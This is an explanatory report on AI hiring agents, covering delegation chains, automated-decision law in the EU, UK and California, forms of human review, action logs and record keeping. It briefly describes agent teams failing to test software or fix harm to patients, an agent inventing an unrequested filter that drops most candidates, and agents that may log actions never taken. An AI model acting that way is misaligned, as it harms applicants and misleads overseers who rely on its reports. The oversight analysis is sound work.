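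Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Software cannot pay damages, so in practice its vendor would be the one accepting liability. In recruitment, a sensible place for a firebreak is just before a rejection, because rejections are hard to undo.

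Chains can also go wrong without any single agent misbehaving. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation studies for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Suppose an intake agent turns "payroll experience" into "has held the title payroll administrator". The evaluation agent applies the new wording, and the messaging agent rejects a wages clerk who has payroll experience but has never held that title. Both agents did what they were told, and neither had any reason to check what the employer originally asked for.

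*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether teams of agents take less responsibility than an agent working alone. It did not study hiring. In the main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals that they could not both meet: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. All the agents in a run used the same model.

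Software built by teams of agents generally missed more sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with the two less capable models. But more capable models did not always do worse. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

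Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. A language model labelled the behaviours, and this kind of analysis cannot fully establish cause. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

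The attempted remedies are more useful to an employer. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not close the sepsis gap either. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent assigned to check the whole system and given the power to change any part of it.

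The experiments covered only Claude models given deliberately conflicting goals, and recruitment agents may behave differently. But hiring has problems that no single step reveals. In the payroll example, women passed the agent's screening less often than men. An intake agent, an evaluation agent and a scheduling agent could each do their own job well without any of them comparing the two rates. An employer could have another agent compare them and hold back rejections until someone with the authority to change the criteria has looked into the disparity. That has to be a person, because the checking agent cannot answer to the women affected.

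## When a hiring decision counts as automated and when as human

A recruiter who looks at the agent's rejections before they go out may be making the decisions or merely approving them with a click. Data protection law treats these cases differently. Special rules apply to solely automated decisions, meaning those with serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If a person really made the decision, those rules don't apply, but discrimination law and the ordinary rules on personal data still do.

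As of December 2026, the EU and the UK each have rules on automated decisions in force. California has adopted its own, and employers there must comply from 1 January 2027.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble lists "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The article covers automated processing of any kind, so it can apply to a simple knock-out rule as well as a language model.

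It was less clear whether the article covered software that only produces a score for somebody else to use. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided this in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

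Under the Court's test, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that software had done the calculating. The effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Producing the score was therefore an automated decision in itself, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

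The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, would have no duty to explain it, and the bank might have to explain the score without knowing how it was calculated.

An employer that buys scores from a vendor can create the same gap. But the judgment may not carry over to every recruitment product, because SCHUFA was an independent company with its own database, while many vendors run their software on the employer's behalf. The judgment still makes it hard for an employer to argue that a score was only preparatory if its recruiters rejected nearly everyone who scored badly.

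The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks did. If a recruiter confirms 416 of the agent's 420 payroll rejections, the case looks like SCHUFA, but a court's ruling is hard to predict if the recruiter confirms 340. The finding also concerned refusals. A low score can be enough to reject a candidate even if a high score doesn't determine the outcome, so the same software could be making decisions about the people at the bottom of a ranking and only advising on those at the top.

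### When EU law permits an automated rejection

The CJEU treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not the candidate invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the candidate, a law authorises it, or the candidate has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because candidates may reasonably fear that they will be rejected if they refuse.

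Employers have a better chance of relying on necessity. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and might be unable to draw up a shortlist without automated sifting. The payroll employer has 600 applications and could read them all in 50 hours, which is inconvenient but possible.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing this exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The payroll employer would benefit directly. The digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council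 of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

Regulators have begun to enforce the law on automated decisions in cases about work. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about this. Uber has appealed, and no court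 has given a final ruling.

On 11 November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027, with a focus on tools that screen candidates. National authorities take part voluntarily, so the action may have little effect on candidates in some countries.

### The UK's change from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change in the *Introduction* to its findings on recruitment as one from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Employers may now let software make significant decisions on almost any lawful basis, including their own legitimate interests, if they provide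 the safeguards.

Automated decisions that use special category data, which includes health, ethnicity and religion, are still unlawful unless the employer meets a further condition. This could affect many recruitment agents, because those that read whole CVs will sometimes read about an illness or a role in a church.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

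During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers it suspected of using automated recruitment tools. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably making automated decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. Because of how the ICO chose the employers, the proportion is not an estimate for the whole country.

In the ICO's main example, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Decisions about the greens in the same hiring round may well count as human. An employer can therefore describe its whole process as "human-led" only if recruiters consider every application carefully, not just the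 best ones.

The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review. The two surveys may have asked different people different questions. Employers may also describe the same process differently, with some counting a manager's glance as human review and others calling the rejection fully automated.

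Instead of passing off a token review as a human decision, a UK employer can now let the agent reject the 420 payroll applicants, tell them the decision was automated and provide the safeguards, which include a way to have a person review the decision. An EU employer can do this only if one of the three exceptions applies.

The finer points are not settled. The ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026) and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Regulations in force since May also require it to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). The ICO also ran a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that when the ICO announced the call, a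 director said an agent's autonomy did not excuse poor compliance.

### Criteria that a person set in advance

For software that scores people, the ICO mostly rejects the argument that an employer took the decision itself when it wrote the criteria. Designing or configuring a model happens long before anyone applies, so it cannot change the result for a particular applicant.

The ICO's draft guidance excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. On that reading, the UK rules might not cover a program that rejects everyone without a forklift licence, but would cover an agent that judges who is a "strong communicator".

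This makes some sense, because an employer who sets a clear rule has already settled the result. But the age limits that the EEOC alleged in the iTutorGroup case were also rules set by a human, and rejection under them would matter greatly to applicants. Discrimination law would still apply to those limits. Employers could also abuse the exclusion by calling "relevant payroll experience" a rule and leaving the agent to decide what is relevant. The final guidance should limit the exclusion to criteria that need no interpretation.

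### California's narrower test

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, which include hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules protect job applicants as well as customers, but only if the business is large enough or handles enough personal data to fall under the state's privacy act.

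The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

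An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score used as a key factor. The regulator removed this in 2025 after businesses objected. California's final test is therefore probably narrower than the one in SCHUFA. A recruiter who reads each file properly and still agrees with the agent 99% of the time counts as involved under California's rules, but under the CJEU's wording one could argue that the score was the decision.

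### The payroll candidates under each test

In the payroll example, the agent rejected 420 applicants, held 140 for a recruiter and invited 40 to interview. It also read the profiles of 4,920 people it never contacted.

| Outcome | EU (in force) | UK (in force) | California (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 rejected, files unread | Automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies | Automated, and lawful with safeguards | Automated, and lawful if the employer meets the new duties |
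| 140 held for a recruiter | Human, unless the recruiter nearly always follows a low score | Human for each applicant whose file the recruiter weighs | Human if the recruiter meets the three conditions |
| 40 invited | Automated, but perhaps not significant | Automated, but perhaps not significant | Probably automated, since the rules cover granting an opportunity as well as denying it |
| 4,920 never contacted | Probably no significant decision | Probably no significant decision | Probably no significant decision |

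Held applicants are harder to classify than rejected ones, because their result depends on what the recruiter does next. Suppose the recruiter works down the agent's list of 140, finds enough good people after 50 files and closes the vacancy. No one has assessed the other 90, who lost out because of the order in which the agent listed them. An employer that wants to call all 140 decisions human needs a person to read every file, which takes just under 12 hours at five minutes each.

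Putting an applicant on hold might also count as a decision. The Dutch authority objected to Uber's temporary suspensions as well as its permanent ones, but suspended drivers lost income, while an applicant on hold loses only time. A short hold is unlikely to have a significant effect, but one that lasts until the job is no longer open has the same effect as a rejection.

The 40 invited applicants have little reason to complain, but their invitations may harm the people on hold, who are competing for the remaining interview places. An employer should therefore check how the agent chose whom to invite, even if the law does not require human review.

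The people never contacted have the weakest case, though not a hopeless one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accepts that the content an online platform's recommender system shows someone may amount to a "decision" under Article 22(1), notably if the consequences can be serious. By analogy, a sourcing agent that determines whom a recruiter sees could be taking decisions about the people it leaves out. Missing one message about a payroll job is a minor loss, but someone whom a widely used agent passed over for every payroll job in a city would be worse off than most of the 420, who at least know that they applied and failed. Article 22 applies to one decision at a time, so it is difficult to use against this kind of accumulated harm.

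### What a reviewer needs

The tests overlap on what a person must bring to a decision: time, information, competence and the power to change the result.

Time is the easiest to measure. Reviewing the 420 rejections takes 35 hours at five minutes each and 70 minutes at ten seconds each. In ten seconds a recruiter can read a score and a recent job title, but cannot work out that ten years as a wages clerk is payroll experience. Whatever its policy, an employer that allows 70 minutes has in effect decided that nobody will read the files.

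The reviewer also needs information from outside the agent. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, the recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, and can also consult the CVs. A score alone, such as "5.5 out of 10", is of little use because it doesn't show the recruiter which facts to check. When Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, it found little or no explanation of how the software turned a CV into a number.

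Competence means knowing the job and how the software tends to fail. Power means being able to stop a rejection before it goes out, without being penalized for it. A recruiter whose manager counts files per hour formally has this power, but using it slows them down and counts against them.

The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment and selection. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that place these systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers, such as employers, to assign oversight to people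 with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies to recruitment systems yet, because amendments to the Act postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records the amendments' adoption on 29 June 2026.

Article 14 does not require a person to review each decision. An employer could have a trained supervisor who watches the payroll agent, understands its faults and can switch it off, even though nobody reads any of the 420 rejections before they go out. That might satisfy Article 14 and still breach Article 22. An employer might also satisfy Article 22 but breach Article 14 if recruiters read every file but nobody compares the pass rates of men and women. Employers need to review individual decisions to protect each applicant, and also to monitor the system's results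 for patterns.

### How recruiters and other reviewers behave

The recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues overwhelmingly felt that they controlled their hiring decisions, but some described little checking of the AI's output. One, who used an AI agent for screening, could move the 15% of candidates it approved to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to. Another said she did not need to double-check which applicants her office's AI tool filtered out. A third put AI summaries of interviews in candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said it was very uncommon for anyone to look at the transcripts.

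Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" in hiring, because it shapes the job description, the interview questions and the summaries before the recruiter decides anything. None of the legal tests clearly covers a recruiter who reads every file with care and has full authority, but judges each candidate by a rubric that a language model wrote. Some recruiters, especially junior ones, also seemed to be losing the skill to judge for themselves, and competence is one of the ICO's requirements.

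The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited 19 of the 560 people they messaged on LinkedIn and three more through contacts. All of them were in the United States and used generative AI in hiring. They described their own behaviour from memory, and nobody checked whether they had advanced or rejected the right applicants.

The University of Washington experiment described earlier, in which participants tended to follow a biased AI, measured behaviour directly. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports that participants worked through 1,526 hiring scenarios covering 16 high-status and low-status occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and signalled race through names and membership of affinity groups. They simulated the AI, so they could set how strongly it favoured a group. When it favoured no racial group, participants chose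 all groups at equal rates.

In some conditions, the biased AI's recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes.

This is strong evidence that a human reviewer does not automatically remove an AI's bias, but weaker evidence about recruiters. Surati and colleagues note that the experiment included no human resources professionals and looked at isolated recommendations. An experienced recruiter has more to go on, and a bad hire for an actual vacancy has consequences. On the other hand, the participants considered five candidates at a time rather than 420.

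### The case for less human discretion

More human involvement can also make hiring worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), the study of 15 service companies mentioned earlier, found that managers who more often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and a manager could overrule it by, for instance, hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, which matters in jobs with high turnover.

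If managers had overruled the test because they had useful information that it did not measure, their hires should have stayed longer. The hires did not stay longer, which suggests that many of the managers were biased or wrong. The companies would probably have done better by limiting managers' discretion.

Managers chose when to overrule the test, so this part of the study is not an experiment, and length of employment is only one measure of a good hire. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that recruiters should overrule software more often, since a reviewer who reinstates a rejected wages clerk is overruling it just as a manager does by hiring a yellow applicant.

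In interviews by Surati and colleagues, some recruiters faced with many polished AI-written applications had gone back to gut instinct, "vibe checks" and a sense of cultural fit. One treated words in bold type as a warning sign. But one participant said ChatGPT had shortlisted an applicant she had been reluctant to consider because a colleague already knew the applicant. The applicant did well on the assessments and got the job.

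How often a reviewer overrules the agent is a poor measure of how good the review is. Suppose 48 of the 420 payroll rejections are wrong, and a recruiter reverses 42 of the 420, agreeing with the agent 90% of the time. A careful recruiter might reverse only wrong rejections, but one choosing at random would correct about five and pass 37 people whom the agent had rightly rejected.

A sensible employer would therefore let a recruiter overrule the agent by pointing to a fact in the file that it missed or misread, but would be wary, given Hoffman, Kahn and Li's result, if the recruiter merely had a good feeling about someone. This approach is compatible with the legal tests in the UK and California, which depend on whether the reviewer can change the result, not on how often they do.

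SCHUFA is harder to reconcile with this, because it gives weight to how closely people follow a score. A tool that recruiters were right to follow in 99% of cases would look like a decision-maker. That is harsh on the employer, but it makes sense for the 1% of applicants the tool gets wrong, who need protection because recruiters trust it.

### Four ways to arrange human review

An employer can have a person approve each action, approve actions in batches, review only the rejections, or check a sample afterwards. In the payroll example, the agent's main actions are 420 rejections, 40 invitations and 80 messages to people who have not applied.

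| Form of review | Time for the payroll vacancy | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 45 hours at five minutes each | Individual mistakes of every kind | Mistakes late in the pile, when attention fades |
| Approval of rejections in a batch | 70 minutes at ten seconds each | Crude errors that affect many people | The wages clerk |
| Review of rejections only | 35 hours at five minutes each | Wrongful rejections | Unsuitable messages and biased invitations |
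| Later sampling of 60 rejections | 5 hours at five minutes each | Common errors | Rare errors |

Approving each action offers the most protection in theory, but at five minutes each it takes nearly as long as reading all 600 applications without an agent. Employers will be tempted to keep the approvals but spend less time on each one. Reviewing only the rejections is a better use of the time, because a wrongful rejection ends the process for the applicant, while a recruiter can still catch a mistaken invitation at interview. It also reverses the habit the ICO criticised, in which managers read the best applications and skim the worst.

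Approving decisions in a batch will rarely count as meaningful involvement, but a batch can help a recruiter spot mistakes if the agent groups rejections by reason. A recruiter who opens a group labelled "no payroll experience" and sees a dozen wages clerks in it will quickly find the agent's mistake. In a list sorted by score, the same people would be scattered among hundreds of others.

Checking a random sample of rejections can reveal widespread mistakes but often misses rare ones. Suppose a recruiter who recognises every mistake reads 60 of the 420 rejections, chosen at random. If 48 of the 420 are mistaken, the recruiter should find about seven, and the chance of finding none is below one in a thousand. If only four are mistaken, the chance of finding none is 54%. A sample taken after the rejections are sent also comes too late under the ICO's test, which requires influence before the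 decision takes effect, so all 420 rejections would still be solely automated. The employer can improve on this by taking the sample before sending anything and reading all the rejections if it finds mistakes. The law would then treat the rejections as human only if somebody had read them all.

A mixture of these methods probably works best. Suppose the agent rejects 300 of the 420 payroll applicants on a plain fact, such as having no right to work, and the other 120 on its own judgement. Checking a plain fact might take 30 seconds, so the 300 would take two and a half hours. At five minutes each, the 120 would take ten hours. A person would then have looked at every rejection for long enough to change it, in twelve and a half hours instead of 35. Including the 140 held applications, the recruiter would spend about 24 hours on the vacancy, roughly half the time needed to read everything.

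The employer can test whether the recruiter is really reading the applications by adding a few that should pass to the proposed rejections. It also has to check how the agent sorts applications into the two groups. If the agent records "has never held a payroll title" as a plain fact, the wages clerk's application gets only 30 seconds of review.

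## What records an agent must leave

An employer can find out why the wages clerk's application got only 30 seconds of review by looking up how the agent sorted it. This requires an action log, a time-stamped record of what the agent saw, did and was permitted to do.

A scoring tool requires fewer records than an agent because it takes a CV and a set of criteria and produces a score. If the employer keeps the score with the CV, the criteria and the software version, an investigator can run the same file again, or edit a job title and see whether the score changes. The score may vary between runs, as it did in Privacy International's tests, but repeating the run will show by how much.

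An agent also chooses what to read and what to do next. Suppose two agents each give the same applicant 41 out of 100 and send a rejection. One read only the CV, while the other also searched the web and confused the applicant with someone of the same name. Only a record of the searches would reveal the mistake. Zhao and Wei call the path an agent takes through a case a "trajectory" and warn that a successful final result can hide unsafe steps, stale facts or incomplete coverage.

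Messages and status changes matter for the same reason. An agent may ask an applicant for a certificate, receive it and never pass it to the part of the system that evaluates applications. It may put someone on hold for three weeks, then reject them when the vacancy closes. The final score would show neither problem. Running the agent again may not reproduce the problem, because web pages change and the applicant won't send the certificate again.

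### A log for one rejected applicant

Suppose the wages clerk is applicant 317 of the 600, and the agent had permission to send rejections by itself. A useful log would contain at least the following.

| Field | Entry for applicant 317 | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria version | Version 3, "two years of payroll experience". The recruiter approved it on Monday at 09:10 | What the employer asked for |
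| Criterion as applied | "Has held the title payroll administrator". The intake agent wrote this | Whether the requirement changed on the way |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, vendor's release number, full instructions, randomness setting | Whether anyone can repeat the judgement |
| Data consulted | CV and application form, no web search | Whether the agent missed a document or read one it should not have |
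| Evidence for each criterion | Payroll experience: "wages clerk, ten years", not met. Right to work: stated on form, met. Payroll software: nothing found, unknown | Which facts the agent relied on, by its own account |
| Action | Changed status from "new" to "rejected" and sent an email (copy attached) | What happened to the applicant |
| Permission relied on | May reject anyone who fails a requirement (P3). The head of HR granted this until the vacancy closes | Whether the agent had authority |
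| Approver | None | Whether a person made the decision |
| Time | Opened file on Wednesday at 02:13:51, changed status at 02:13:58, sent email at 02:14:02 | The order of events, and whether anyone could have stepped in |
| Reversal | The recruiter reopened the application the next Monday and counted the wages job as payroll experience | Whether the employer corrected the mistake, and who did it |

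The first two rows show that the error came from the intake agent's rewording, so the employer can search the log for everyone who failed the reworded requirement. If the rewording caused 40 of the 48 wrong rejections, the recruiter can find those 40 without reading all 420 files.

If a recruiter had approved the rejection, the approver field should record the recruiter's name, how long they had the file open, and what the screen showed. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about human oversight in general. Companies tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence, but they need a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

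Most of this log should come from the systems the agent uses, such as the email system, because a language model can generate a record of an email that was never sent. The employer should also store the log where the agent cannot edit it, and record any reversal as a new entry. If the recruiter's correction overwrote the old status, applicant 317 would appear never to have been rejected, and the employer would lose its best evidence of the fault.

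### Logging the people an agent passed over

Sourcing is harder to log because most of the people affected have no application to attach a record to. The 4,920 people whom the payroll agent never messaged could have been ruled out at several points, and each point needs its own record.

| Where people dropped out | Number | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| The search never returned them | Unknown | Every query in order, with the date and the database searched |
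| A location filter removed them | 3,000 | The rule, who set it and how it treated missing addresses |
| They ranked too low for the agent to evaluate | 1,700 | Their positions and the cut-off |
| The agent evaluated them but sent no message | 220 | The evidence for each criterion |

If the recruiter never specified a location, the second row shows that the agent made up a rule that removed 60% of the 5,000 profiles.

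The log should include the queries the agent abandoned. LinkedIn's assistant rewrites its searches in response to its own evaluations. An agent recruiting for a payroll job might search for wages clerks, give them low scores and drop the term from its next query. Someone who saw only the last query would think the agent had never searched for them.

A log cannot list the people the search did not return, but an investigator can estimate how many there were by adding "wages clerk" to the recorded query and rerunning it. This works best within days of the original search, because profiles change.

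### Proof of who acted and who allowed it

A log entry reading "permission: may reject" is weak evidence that an agent was allowed to reject candidates if the agent could have written the entry without that permission. Two lines of research address this problem for AI agents in general.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan et al. (2024) propose three measures: identifiers that show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. In recruitment, a candidate could see from an identifier attached to a message that software had written it, and an investigator could see which agent's log to open. Luna, the shopkeeping agent, did not always disclose at the start of a call that it was an AI. Chan et al. acknowledge that such records can threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds them. For example, a vendor that logged every candidate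 its agents approached would know a great deal about who was looking for work.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) addresses permission by building on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website through another and give apps limited access to their accounts. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. When the payroll agent tried to reject applicant 317, the applicant tracking system would check that the head of HR had issued the delegation, that it covered rejections and that it had not expired. If any check failed, the system would block the rejection.

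This lets another system verify what the agent was permitted to do, but not whether the permission was wise or the agent used it well. A token that allows the agent to reject "anyone who fails a requirement" would have passed every check in the wages clerk's case. South and colleagues want to translate permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules, but a computer can enforce "may change status to rejected" far more easily than "may reject people without payroll experience".

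Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority included similar ideas in its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that organisations record delegations of authority. As a general rule, people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a junior recruiter who may draft rejections but not send them could not authorise an agent to send them.

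### How long employers and vendors must keep records

The main legal duties differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| Rule | Who must do what | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers must build high-risk systems that can log events automatically | Lifetime of the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control | Six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
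| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers, such as employers, must keep the logs under their control | Six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| California's employment rules on automated decision systems | Employers must keep employment records, including automated-decision data | Four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| China's Provisions on the Administration of Online Recruitment Services | Recruitment platforms must keep job advertisements and service information | Three years after the service ends | In force since 1 March 2021 |

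The EU duties are vague about what a recruitment system must record. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system and to support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, but it does not list explaining one person's rejection as a purpose. It sets minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record who verified each result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A vendor could probably comply with a much less detailed log than the one for applicant 317.

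Some systems may escape the duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Vendors that replace their language model every few months will have to work out whether each replacement is a substantial modification, and they have an incentive to decide that it isn't.

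Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both give six months as the minimum period for keeping logs, and say the period must suit the system's purpose. Recruitment logs should be kept longer, because discrimination usually becomes visible only across many applicants. Uber's fine in October 2026, for example, concerned conduct from as early as 2018. An employer that deleted its logs after six months could not show them to an investigator who arrived a year later.

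California's four-year record-keeping period is more realistic (Mayer Brown, 2025). The state's Civil Rights Council, which is separate from its privacy regulator, wrote these rules, and they took effect on 1 October 2025 (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*). They define automated-decision data to include a system's inputs as well as its outputs, so keeping only the final scores would be risky. The Chinese provisions are older than today's recruitment agents and concern platforms. They help establish which jobs a platform advertised, but not why an agent rejected someone.

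### Keeping enough and deleting enough

The GDPR, however, requires an organisation to limit personal data to what it needs and not to keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Data protection law takes precedence over Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act where they conflict. The GDPR lets an employer refuse a deletion request if it needs the data to defend a legal claim, but that does not justify storing every file indefinitely in case somebody sues.

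The conflict is sharpest in sourcing, where the employer must keep a record of 4,920 people who never applied, and may not know the employer exists, to show whom the agent passed over. That record could do more harm than the missed message about a payroll job, particularly if someone's poor evaluation resurfaced in a later search. It makes sense to keep the queries, rules and totals for years but delete names and individual evaluations after a few months, and to prevent the agent from reading its old logs.

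For applicants, the employer could keep the log for years and delete the full CV sooner. But once the CV is deleted, nobody can rerun the application or look for evidence that the agent missed. The log for applicant 317 quotes the words "wages clerk, ten years", so a reader would still spot the mistake. If the agent had overlooked that job altogether, only the CV would show the mistake.

Testing for discrimination can require more personal data. An employer cannot compare pass rates by ethnicity without knowing candidates' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since the summer, loosened this restriction. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the AI Act's legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Deployers now can too, where it is strictly necessary, though the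 law does not require these tests. Orrick lists the safeguards, which include trying non-sensitive or synthetic data first, replacing names with codes, limiting access and deleting the data promptly.

Missing data can also weaken a discrimination claim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's software discriminates by age, among other things. The company argued in November 2026 that the applicants' expert had not analysed age at all, because the data they had obtained did not include it (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that missing data can hurt US employers too, because a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact if an employer fails to keep data on it.

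### Records that applicants could not get

Two rulings in *Mobley* during 2026 concerned records that existed but the applicants could not obtain. In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The applicants asked for the application data of Workday's customers and for the company's own tests of its software for bias. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May.

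A party has to hand over only what is in its possession, custody or control. Workday's standard contract said that customers owned their data and allowed Workday to disclose it if the law required, but customers could go to court to stop this. Beeler therefore found that Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand, and so did not control it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the outside parties the applicants had subpoenaed were meanwhile telling them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work together on a solution.

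The district judge, Rita Lin, then asked for a new review of whether Workday at least possessed the data, since it was stored on the company's servers. In July the answer was again no, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). The data was in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts prohibited it from freely accessing.

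This seems right for privacy, because an employer would not want its software supplier to browse its applicants' files. But it means applicants have to pursue employers one at a time, and the people who have joined the case applied to hundreds of them.

The bias tests raised a different issue, attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. The applicants argued that test data and computer code are not communications, and that engineers had written the code. Beeler held that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. The lawyers' selection could reveal how they were thinking about the case. Favro writes in *AI Governance* that Beeler considered the tests relevant, though not the best evidence of disparate impact.

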